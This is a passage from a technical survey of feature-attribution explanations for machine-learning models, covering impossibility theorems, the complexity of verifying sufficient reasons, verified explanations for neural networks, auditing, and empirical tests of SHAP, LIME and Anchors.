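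The theorem takes the worst case over models, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that people are wrong half the time about the models they use in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they state that the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline has a mean of zero. Their stated conditions also allow a baseline that is the single value 0.9. With that baseline and n = 2, the signs differ in less than 1% of cases, because a baseline so close to the input makes the score resemble the slope.

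Their experiments are stronger evidence about practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether the feature's score shows which direction of change raises the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was comparable to guessing on images.

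A defender of the scores can reply that 0.3 is a correct answer to another question, namely how much a mark of 60 adds compared with a mark of 0. This gives up the use that many people make of the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Gradients are more reliable for very small changes, provided that something limits how quickly the slope can vary. (The proposition to this effect omits the condition, but a model can be flat at x and steep right beside it.)

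For larger changes, the recommended test is to alter the feature and record the model's output. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a ten-pixel watermark's effect on a model of limited steepness, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

### Recourse against robustness

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) drop the sum rule and linearity and allow any scores. They treat the list of scores as a direction in which to change the input. Someone at x can move a distance of at most δ and wants the outcome to improve by at least τ. The scores are recourse sensitive if they point towards a satisfactory input whenever the person can reach one. Only their direction matters, and any direction that works is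 acceptable.

The other requirement, robustness, is that the scores must change continuously with x, so that people with almost identical data get similar advice. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs and is sometimes but not always met, there is a continuous model for which no scores satisfy both requirements.

The simplest example is f(x) = x², with a single feature. Suppose people can move by at most 2 and want to raise the output by at least 2. Moving right is enough for everyone with x ≥ −0.5, and moving left is enough for everyone with x ≤ 0.5. If the sign of the score gives the direction to move, the score must be negative below −0.5, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.5, where only moving right works. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either would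 work.

Van Erven ran into a case like this when an automatic check rejected his photograph for a Dutch railway card. In a version the researchers built, the check accepts a photograph if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, making the background either lighter or darker would increase the contrast. For one such photograph, the gradient methods scored every pixel zero, SHAP gave nearly zero everywhere, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Changing the photograph according to any of these scores would not have increased the contrast.

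Counterfactual explanations satisfy recourse but not continuity. Suppose a classifier rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. The nearest accepted point lies directly outward from the centre, so two people on opposite sides of the centre get opposite advice, however close together they are. At the centre, every direction is equally good.

Defenders of attributions are also most likely to reject the premise of recourse sensitivity. Fokkema and colleagues fault Integrated Gradients on the function e^(−x²), where the goal is to lower the output. With 0 as the baseline, the score is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative for every x except 0. If the sign is read as the direction to move, someone far to the right should move left, towards the peak, which raises the output. But Sundararajan and colleagues defined the score as a contribution, not as advice. Under that definition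 the negative value is correct, because the person's x gives a lower output than the baseline.

For someone who does want advice, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before robustness, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. They warn against ignoring the jumps as rare, because everyone near a jump has a close neighbour who gets very different advice. Both requirements hold if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because the nearest accepted point is then unique and moves continuously as the input changes. Few models beyond linear ones guarantee a convex set.

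The explanation can also return all the directions that work instead of just one. The functions that Amgoud and Cooper study already return sets of explanations. The conflict also disappears with yes/no features, because no two different applicants are arbitrarily close and so every function of their data is continuous.

With one feature, Fokkema and colleagues show exactly when the conflict arises. They assign each person who is not already satisfied but can reach a satisfactory input to "left" or "right", according to a direction that works for that person. Continuous advice exists if and only if some assignment ensures that neither group contains a boundary point of the other. For x², everyone can reach a satisfactory input, so the two groups fill the whole line and one must contain a boundary point of the other.

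### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Robustness compares two people under one model. Caraker and colleagues compare two models trained on the same kind of data. Their theorem concerns the importance of a feature across a dataset, for example its average absolute SHAP score, and uses three requirements for a ranking of features:

- Faithful: if model f gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
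- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking places one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with the sum rule.

The Rashomon property is the premise that, for two strongly correlated features j and k, there are two good models f and f′ such that f gives the higher importance to j and f′ gives it to k. In the proof, completeness requires the ranking to place one feature above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for f′, but faithfulness to f′ requires k above j.

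The premise is plausible when the two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping them inside a model then produces an equally accurate model with their importances swapped.

With these definitions, the impossibility doesn't depend on completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j, so no single ranking can be faithful to both models. A tie doesn't help, because it fails to place j above k when f does. It resolves the conflict only under a weaker notion of faithfulness, in which a ranking can't reverse the model's order but doesn't have to place either feature above the other. Caraker and colleagues rely on this weaker notion when they count a tie as perfectly faithful.

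They checked the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The checked core assumes only the Rashomon property. Their full development contains 305 theorems and lemmas and relies on 16 axioms. One axiom is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model's trees split on it, which holds only roughly in their tests. They also found two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the axioms while formalising them. Whether the models trained on a given dataset have the Rashomon property must be tested empirically.

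To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of the two features. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 93% among datasets with at least 20 features and 35% among smaller ones.

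They consider 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But 20 models can also overcount unstable pairs. A pair that reverses in only 5% of models would still cross the threshold about 8% of the time, and a dataset with hundreds of pairs has many chances for this to happen.

Correlated features can keep a stable order when one is clearly more important than the other. For this reason, two features with a correlation of 0.82 in data on breast tumours reversed order in only 2% of comparisons, while the largest perimeter and the largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98, reversed in 48%. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the correlated pairs was unstable. Instability also requires a source of variation between training runs. When XGBoost used all the rows and columns for every tree, 50 different seeds produced identical rankings.

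### Averaging over models

The remedy, called DASH, trains many models and averages each feature's importance over them. If two features play symmetric roles, their expected averages are equal. Actual averages almost never match exactly, so a practical version reports a tie when the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors. For features with a real difference Δ in average importance, where the difference varies between models with standard deviation σ, the number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time is about

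M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ².

For the perimeter and area of the tumours, this gives about 120 models. The order still reversed in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages of 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so all averages of 50 different models would have been identical.

### Whether two models should have the same explanation

The theorem depends mainly on stability, which is open to a basic objection because two models can use different features, and then their explanations should differ. An explanation function always explains a particular classifier, but stability requires an explanation that doesn't depend on the classifier. Stability is therefore a requirement on the data and the training procedure.

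Suppose a college's classifier admits people with E = 1 and W = 1, and a retrained version admits people with E = 1 and G = 1. If work experience and good grades nearly always occur together, the two can be equally accurate. Averaging them makes W and G equally important, which is true of neither classifier, since each ignores one of those features. The first version admits our applicant, who has work experience but low grades, and the second rejects them, so we shouldn't expect one explanation to cover both decisions.

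Caraker and colleagues draw the same distinction between what a specific model learned and what its whole class of models learns. They assign faithfulness to the first and stability to the second, and add that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP. But their main application concerns individual decisions. In the United States, lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. In their example, one random seed leads to a notice that cites insufficient income, and another to a notice that cites too much debt relative to income. They call this a compliance risk and propose naming both factors jointly as the main risk factors.

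If the lender's actual model relied on the debt ratio and hardly used income, the joint notice would give the applicant a reason that played almost no part in the refusal. The same problem affects audits for discrimination. Caraker and colleagues compare such an audit to a coin toss when a stand-in for a protected feature is correlated with a harmless one, but the toss happens during training. Once the lender has chosen a model, an average over models that nobody uses could hide whether the chosen one relies on the stand-in.

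The case for stability is stronger when the explanation has to remain useful after the model is replaced. An applicant who spends a year raising their income may face a retrained model that gives more weight to debt. A medical researcher wants to know which measurements predict a disease, regardless of the random seed. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for refusal varied among 25 models for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. In another simulated dataset, income and the debt ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped ranks only 8% of the time, well below the 50% in the example of the notices.

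When people need to understand a deployed model, for instance to debug it, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores alongside the average and warning that the order of the correlated features may change after retraining. A credit notice could likewise give the reason that applied to the decision and add that the reason might be different after retraining.

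## What it costs to check an axiom by proof or computation

A lender that gives a rejected applicant a reason may also have to show that the reason is true of the model that made the decision. How much work this takes depends on the logical form of the claim. One example is enough to prove that something exists. One counterexample refutes a claim about every instance, but confirming such a claim takes a proof or a check of every case. A random sample can be used to estimate an average, but not to determine it exactly.

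### Existential and universal axioms

| Requirement | Form | What refutes it | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label recovery | There is a decoder with an error rate of at most ε₀ | A proof that every decoder errs more often | One such decoder |
| Information completeness | Every function almost independent of the explanation predicts the label badly | One such function that predicts it well | A proof |
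| Sufficiency | Every instance that contains the set of literals has the predicted label | One instance with another label | A proof, or a check of every such instance |
| No superfluous literal | For every literal in the reason, there is an instance that shows it is needed | One literal that can be dropped | One instance per literal |
| Coherence | For every two instances with different labels, their explanations contradict each other | One compatible pair of explanations | A proof, or a check of every pair |

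For the function that returns only the exam result, the decoder described earlier shows that label recovery holds with ε₀ = 1/16. If we could only sample applicants, 1,000 fresh cases would usually be enough to estimate its error rate to within 1.5 percentage points. Failing to find a good decoder proves much less, because the explanation may contain the label in a form that nobody thought to decode. But perfect label recovery is easy to refute. Our applicant and Ann both receive the explanation "passed the exam" but have different labels, so no decoder can be right about both.

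Information completeness ranges over functions of the input, which far outnumber the inputs. Even the 16 applicants allow 65,536 yes/no functions. One function is still enough to refute it. If the explanation is work experience alone, the exam result is independent of it and predicts all but one of the labels, so α is at most 1/16. To confirm information completeness, one can use the theorem by Wolf, Galanti and Hazan that label recovery implies it when there are two classes. A single decoder with a low error rate then gives a lower bound on α that holds against all rival functions.

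Two explanations of different predictions refute Coherence if they do not contradict each other, and checking this requires no further access to the classifier. Confirming Coherence for the admission classifier requires comparing explanations for all 63 pairs of an admitted and a denied applicant. With 30 yes/no features and two classes of equal size, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

### Proving a formula and checking an output

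Coherence, as Amgoud and colleagues define it, also covers every classifier and every sample. No computation can check them all, so only a proof can fully establish the axiom. The proof for sufficient reasons takes three short steps.

Such a proof concerns a mathematical function. A program meant to compute that function may contain a bug, stop early or use an approximation, and the theorem then doesn't apply to its output. Checking a particular output covers only one prediction, but it works however the output was produced. A set of literals that someone guessed, or read off a list of LIME weights, is a guaranteed reason if a check over the whole input space succeeds.

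Some checks of outputs take little computation but are weak. The sum rule requires our applicant's scores to add up to 9/16, as the Shapley values do. But a program that gave the whole 9/16 to the exam and nothing to the other features would also pass.

### Checking a sufficient reason

Testing whether a set of literals is sufficient over the whole input space is co-NP-complete, according to a result cited by Amgoud and colleagues and by Cooper and Amgoud. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here that proof is a counterexample, such as Ann for the claim that {E = 1} guarantees admission. "Complete" means that every other problem in co-NP can be quickly translated into this one, so a fast algorithm for it would solve them all quickly. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers expect none exists.

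Checking sufficiency can be hard even for the empty set, which is sufficient for Admit exactly when the classifier admits everyone. If the classifier is an arbitrary logical formula, checking this means deciding whether the formula is always true, which is the standard example of a co-NP-complete problem.

Some kinds of classifier are much easier to check. In a decision tree, a proposed reason is sufficient if it contradicts the path to every leaf that has a different label. Checking these paths takes time that grows with the size of the tree, not with the number of possible inputs.

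Testing the same set of literals on a sample of m cases with n features takes time proportional to mn, whatever the classifier, because the test only compares the literals with cases whose labels are already known. For 1,000 cases and 30 features, that is at most 30,000 comparisons, but the result applies only to those 1,000 cases.

Finding a reason is harder than checking one, and the difficulty depends on what "minimal" means. The deletion procedure finds a reason with no superfluous literal and needs only one sufficiency check per literal. Finding a reason with the fewest literals requires deciding whether some set of at most B features keeps the label the same under every completion. Even a correct guess at this set can't be confirmed quickly, because checking that it is sufficient is co-NP-complete.

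*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the smallest sufficient set of features for a neural network's prediction is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. Σ₂ᴾ is a complexity class one level above NP and co-NP. Under standard assumptions, the number of sufficiency checks must grow exponentially in the worst case, and each check is itself a hard problem.

### What random testing can establish

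If a proposed reason leaves 20 yes/no features free, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 completions. A computer that makes 10,000 predictions a second can check them all in under two minutes, and the result is a proof. With 40 free features, the same computer would need about three and a half years.

One can instead draw completions at random. If a fraction p of them change the label, the chance that 3,000 independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.001. So if 3,000 draws turn up no counterexample, the violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't involve the number of features, so the bound is the same for 40 free features as for 20.

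The universal claim is still unproved. If the rate were just under 0.1%, about 1,000 of the 1,048,576 completions would be counterexamples. If there were only one, 3,000 random draws would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Finding it with 95% probability would take more than three million draws, three times as many checks as testing every completion once.

The bound also depends on how one samples the completions. If most evenly distributed completions describe people who don't exist, a rate measured over them is weak evidence about real applicants. Sampling from real applicants instead leaves the classifier's behavior on unusual applicants mostly untested.

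### Exact Shapley values

Shapley values are weighted averages, so computing them is naturally a counting problem. The class #P covers problems of counting solutions, whereas NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists. For the admission classifier, finding the average output of 7/16 amounts to counting the seven applicants who get in.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. One direction of the proof follows from the sum rule, which lets anyone who can compute the scores also compute the average.

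When features are independent, SHAP scores are tractable for linear models and decision trees because the model's average output is easy to compute. For a linear model, one inserts the average value of each feature. For a decision tree, one adds up the outputs of the leaves, weighted by their probabilities. For logistic regression, computing either the average or the scores is #P-hard. If the features depend on each other, exact scores can be intractable even for a trivial classifier. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for features that are independent only once the value of one hidden variable is known. They also proved that the problem is #P-hard when the distribution is given by a dataset.

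These results concern exact scores. One can estimate a score by averaging the feature's effect over randomly drawn orders, with random values for the unknown features. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, about 74,000 repetitions are enough to put the estimate within 0.01 of the true score with 95% confidence, for any number of features. That is more than precise enough to distinguish the exam's score of 0.44 from work experience's 0.23. Sampling can't establish that a score is exactly zero, however, and two features with equal scores will usually get slightly different estimates, which violates symmetry.

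### Guaranteed reasons for neural networks

Researchers check a reason for a neural network's prediction with a verifier, a program that takes a network and a region of inputs and either proves that the label is the same throughout, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with a small network that has three inputs and predicts class 2 for (0, 1, 1). To test whether the last two inputs are a sufficient reason, they let the first range from 0 to 1 and compute bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55, so the network always predicts class 2. If the two ranges had overlapped, the test would have been inconclusive, because the computed bounds can be wider than the true ranges.

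Most of this work weakens the guarantee by letting the omitted features change only a little. A typical definition allows each pixel to change by at most ε, for instance 5% of its range. The proof of Coherence then no longer works, because it requires each reason to hold over the whole input space. Two reasons that hold only near their own images may fix different pixels, so a third image, far from those two, can match both reasons even though they support different labels. The definition is useless for yes/no features, since any ε below 1 allows no change and makes the empty set sufficient.

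The main obstacle is the number of checks, since dropping thousands of pixels one at a time takes thousands of calls to the verifier. Bassan and colleagues make each call faster by merging neurons that behave alike and bounding the error this causes. A reason that is sufficient for the smaller network is provably sufficient for the original. If the check fails, they split some of the merged neurons and retry. For traffic signs, this cut the average time per explanation from about six and a half hours to just under three.

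*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) frees many pixels at once. Testing pixels separately isn't enough, because changes that are harmless alone can alter the prediction together. Greg, for example, is still admitted if only his first-time status or only his work experience changes, but he is denied if both change. FAME therefore calculates each rival class's deficit, which is how far its score lies behind, and the most that each pixel could add to that score. A set of pixels can be freed together if their combined contributions stay within every rival's deficit. In one of the paper's examples, the deficits are 10 and 20, and three pixels could add 2, 7 and 3 points to the first rival and 8, 4 and 3 to the second. Any two of these pixels can be freed, but all three could add 12 points to the first rival, more than its deficit of 10.

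When a verifier runs out of time on a feature, as often happens with larger networks, the usual procedure keeps that feature in the explanation, where it looks just as important as the others. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, instead report three groups: features proved irrelevant, features with a counterexample, and undecided features. They also let the undecided features vary while they test the rest. This makes counterexamples easier to find, but a feature's counterexample may then also depend on changes to the undecided features. In their example with nine measurements from a breast tumour, the usual procedure leaves the seventh undecided and proves the eighth irrelevant, but the eighth gets a counterexample once the seventh may vary too.

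*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which keeps the guarantee over the full range of every input. It translates the network into a logical formula and uses a general-purpose solver to derive a condition under which the label cannot change. Each neuron in its networks is either active or inactive, so the number of possible combinations multiplies from layer to layer. To speed up the solver, the method fixes many neurons in the state they have for the given input and adds to the explanation the condition that they stay in that state. The resulting explanation is correct for the original network, and two such explanations for different classes can never conflict. However, the explanation is a formula that relates many inputs and can take up megabytes, so people need further software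 to visualise it.

| Work | Network | How far omitted inputs may vary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and colleagues | Digits: 784 pixels, seven hidden layers of 200 neurons | Within a small region around the image | On average 204 pixels left in the reason after 100 seconds, against 409 for the standard procedure |
| De Palma and colleagues | Digits: about 230,000 rectified linear units | 0.25 per pixel | Counterexamples for a small part of the image |
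| Boumazouza and colleagues | Small photographs: 1,024 pixels, a residual network with five convolutional layers | 2/255 per pixel | On average 476 pixels proved irrelevant in 32 minutes |
| Kolárik and colleagues | Traffic signs and small photographs: 3,072 inputs, up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons | Full range | A formula, usually within a limit of 10 to 15 minutes, with some timeouts |

The network with 230,000 units is by far the largest, but its result is the least complete because many pixels remain undecided. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory on the residual network. The reasons that *FAME* found for that network still contain more than half of each image, and some of those pixels may also be irrelevant.

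Restricting the architecture makes the problem easier. In an additive network, the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Suppose the predicted class leads by 5 points, and freeing each of four features could reduce that lead by at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Because these losses add up, freeing the features with the smallest losses first gives the smallest reason. Here the first two can be freed, but freeing the third would bring the total loss to 6, which exceeds the lead. Refaeli and colleagues report that the number of verifier calls for such networks is at most linear in the number of features, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that it is logarithmic.

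Refaeli and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again once the functions may combine a small, fixed number of features. One of their remedies is a stricter requirement, which lets a free feature take a different value in each function of the sum. In their example, a free feature appears in two functions, which return −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1, so the total is always 1 and the label can't change. Under the stricter requirement, the feature can be 0 in the first function and 1 in the second. Both then return −2, the total falls to −4, and the reason fails. The stricter requirement therefore rejects some sufficient reasons, but every reason it accepts is sufficient.

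None of these methods scales to the largest models in use, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* acknowledges. Verifiers are improving, and *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a test on an image network with 13.6 million neurons, though at a radius of only 0.000075. An explanation would take many such checks, up to 50,176 if each pixel of a standard 224 × 224 input were checked in turn.

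A proof may also describe a slightly different network from the one deployed. Kolárik and colleagues reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round the result of each step. They chose this because sound reasoning about rounded arithmetic is much harder.

### Auditing from outside

All these checks require the network's weights, or at least permission to query the model at will. A rejected applicant has neither, so applicants can only pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions.

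Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two measures that each replace a universal requirement with an average, which can be estimated from such a pool. Consistency is the probability that someone with the same explanation as a given person has the same label. Sufficiency is the probability that someone whom the given person's explanation fits has the same label, even if they received a different explanation.

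If the college explains every decision by the exam result alone, the first measure is 1 for the eight applicants who failed, 7/8 for the seven who were admitted, and 1/8 for Ann, which averages to 0.89. About 740 randomly drawn pairs of people with matching explanations would be enough to estimate the average to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. But if the college gives each person's whole application as the reason, and no two applications are alike, there are no such pairs to draw.

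*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how serious this problem is for continuous data. It treats a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor, for example, is a box in which the label should stay the same. The auditor receives random cases with their labels and explanations, and has to estimate how often the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a fraction γ of its region.

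The number of cases needed depends mainly on the locality λ, the share of the population that falls into the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it must grow roughly as 1/λ, because the auditor learns about an explanation only from other cases that happen to fall into its region. They also give an auditing procedure for which, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

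cases are enough, where ε₁ is the relative tolerance on γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated frequency. With γ = ε₁ = 0.1 and regions that each contain one person in a million, the second term is ten billion.

Small regions are hard to avoid when the data have many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the middle sphere has a different label from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. In 30 dimensions, that limit is about one case in 69 trillion.

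The same arithmetic applies to sufficient reasons. If the features are independent and evenly split, a reason with 20 literals fits one applicant in 1,048,576. The 0.1% bound calculated above requires 3,000 cases that the reason fits. Someone who can query the model can generate them as completions, but someone who must rely on real applicants needs about three billion files to find that many.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's lower bound implies that, for any auditing procedure, there are some classifier and some explanations for which the procedure often gives a wrong estimate. This is narrower than their conclusion that groups of users can never audit explanations in typical high-dimensional settings. The bound also doesn't cover Shapley values, which specify neither a region nor a local classifier. Outsiders can still refute a universal claim. Clive and Bessie, who received opposite loan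 decisions for the same stated reasons, needed only each other's letters to show that the bank's explanations violate Coherence. To prevent such discoveries, a bank could give longer reasons, which apply to fewer people.

*XAudit* (2022) studies the reverse task, in which an auditor uses explanations to learn about the model. In its experiments, the auditor needed considerably fewer queries with explanations than without them, although the worst case remained bad. The paper leaves incorrect explanations to future work, so its auditor has to trust that the explanations are correct, which is what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's auditor is trying to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose appointing a third party with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters and training data. Such an auditor could run a verifier on the network itself, as far as the network's size allows.

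## Testing the axioms on explanation methods in use

Few people who use LIME, SHAP or Anchors check the output with a verifier, so researchers have measured how reliable that output is. They run a method on many predictions and count how often its output breaks a stated requirement. Interpreting the count is harder, because the method may have a different aim, the program may only approximate the method, the test may use inputs that never occur, or the requirement may be a poor one.

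### Counting the exceptions to a rule

Anchors reports an estimate of each rule's precision, the share of matching cases that get the same label. In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, replaced the estimate with a count. They trained small neural networks with weights and activations of −1 or 1 on census records, Lending Club loans and data on reoffending. A logical formula can represent such a network exactly. If one adds formulas for the rule and for the valid inputs, a program called a model counter can estimate

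precision = (cases that fit the rule and get the predicted label) / (cases that fit the rule).

They did this once for all combinations of feature values and once for inputs close to the explained instance. The rules were fairly accurate on some datasets and rather inaccurate on others.

The counts are also approximate. At the settings used, the counter guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with a probability of at least 80%, so the ratio of two counts could be wrong by a factor of 3.24. Narodytska and colleagues relied instead on the errors seen in practice, which were about 4%. Counts with errors of that size can expose a rule that holds half the time, but they can't distinguish a precision of 0.99 from 0.96.

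Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested whether explanations from LIME and Anchors satisfy full sufficiency, which allows no exceptions. They trained boosted trees on five datasets and explained every distinct instance with both methods. LIME requires the user to set the number of features it returns, so they set it to the length of a minimal sufficient reason for the same prediction. A solver then searched for an input that fitted the explanation but had a different label.

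| Dataset | LIME explanations with an exception | Anchors rules with an exception | Average literals in an Anchors rule | Average literals in a minimal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
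| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The lengths of the rules partly explain the failures. On the Lending Club loans, Anchors' rules had almost as many literals as a sufficient reason needs, and nearly all the rules guaranteed the prediction. On the German credit data, the rules had about a quarter as many literals as a minimal sufficient reason. On the COMPAS data, by contrast, 20.6% of LIME's explanations guaranteed the prediction but contained a superfluous literal, which violates Irreducibility.

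Ignatiev gives an overview of this line of work in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*. The same check on SHAP found exceptions for 70.7% of the census instances and 17.0% of the loans. Both rates are between those for LIME and Anchors.

A rule counts as a failure if it has even one exception among millions of inputs, so these rates don't measure how often a rule is wrong. Anchors allows exceptions by design, and LIME comes with no guarantee. However, Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) judges anchors by that description, which makes every exception an error.

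An exception may also be an input that never occurs, but some exceptions are real inputs. In one example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the explanation from Anchors was that it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Finding such an exception, or proving that there is none, took 0.05 to 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

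*A Sea of Words* (2022) studies models so simple that we know which words matter. It proves that a version of Anchors with an exhaustive search gives meaningful explanations of simple if-then rules on text, but can omit a word that occurs too many times. Random deletion rarely removes every copy of such a word, so the samples contain little evidence that its absence would matter.

### Randomising the weights

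A much weaker requirement is that the explanation should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on image classifiers, including an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. Gradient maps changed substantially, as did the maps from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map after the upper layers were randomized.

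If a map stays the same when the weights in some of the classifier's layers are randomized, it cannot show what those layers learned, however convincing it looks. A method passes the test if its map changes, but this proves little, because meaningless numbers computed from the weights would also change.

The test's result can also depend on how one compares the maps. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's summed slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, the outline of a white digit stays visible whatever the weights are, so the map looks almost the same even if many scores have switched sign. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared maps both by eye and with several numerical measures of similarity, with and without the signs.

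### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

Shapley's theorem applies to exact scores, which often take too much computation to obtain. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for arbitrary models, solves the weighted regression described earlier on a sample of the feature sets. It imposes the sum rule as a constraint, so the estimated scores still satisfy that axiom, but they may violate symmetry or the dummy axiom.

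An extreme case shows why. Suppose we average uniformly over unknown features for the admitted applicant, and the sample contains only the sets {E}, {F} and {W}.

1. The average outputs for these sets are 7/8, 3/8 and 1/2, and the base value is 7/16.
2. The regression can match all three exactly, so E gets 7/16, F gets −1/16 and W gets 1/16.
3. G is in none of the sets. It receives whatever is needed to reach the required total of 9/16, which is 2/16.

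The exact scores of F and G are both −11/192. The estimate gives them different scores, which breaks their symmetry, and makes low grades look like an advantage. If unknown features take Dan's values instead, the same three sets give G a score of 1 and every other feature 0. This violates the dummy axiom, because the applicant and Dan have the same grades. The scores add up correctly in both cases, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

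Sampling is unnecessary with four features, because there are only 14 feature sets besides the empty and the full one, but with 30 features there are more than a billion. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of sets sampled, so halving it takes about four times as many. Sarpong and Commey describe KernelSHAP as equal to exact Shapley values in expectation, but a user normally sees the result of one run.

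Linearity holds if the program uses the same sample of sets for every model, but not if it draws new sets for each one. With a fixed sample, the regression's solution is linear in the model's outputs, so the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

SHAP usually makes a second approximation by averaging over a limited number of background cases. With 100 randomly drawn applicants, the estimate of the base value 7/16 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the program uses the same 100 applicants throughout and includes every feature set, all of Shapley's axioms still hold, but for the average over those applicants. A test of the axioms would therefore not detect that the scores differ from those for the whole population.

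### Tests on equally accurate models

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. In metamorphic testing, they check whether outputs relate to each other as they should. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied this to SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Their models predicted Californian house prices from eight features and red wine quality ratings from 11, so they output numbers instead of classes. For each task they trained 85 models and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines. They then shifted individual features of 50 test inputs. The table shows how often each requirement failed.

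| Requirement | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wines, SHAP | Wines, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the highest-scoring feature changes the prediction more than shifting the lowest-scoring one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
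| Shifting a feature with a score near zero hardly affects the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in about the same ratio as their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods fail the first requirement less often than random scores, which would fail it about half the time, so their scores carry information about the models. Comparing all the features gives similar results. The rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on houses, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wines. Spieker and colleagues attribute the difference to the wines' correlated chemical measurements.

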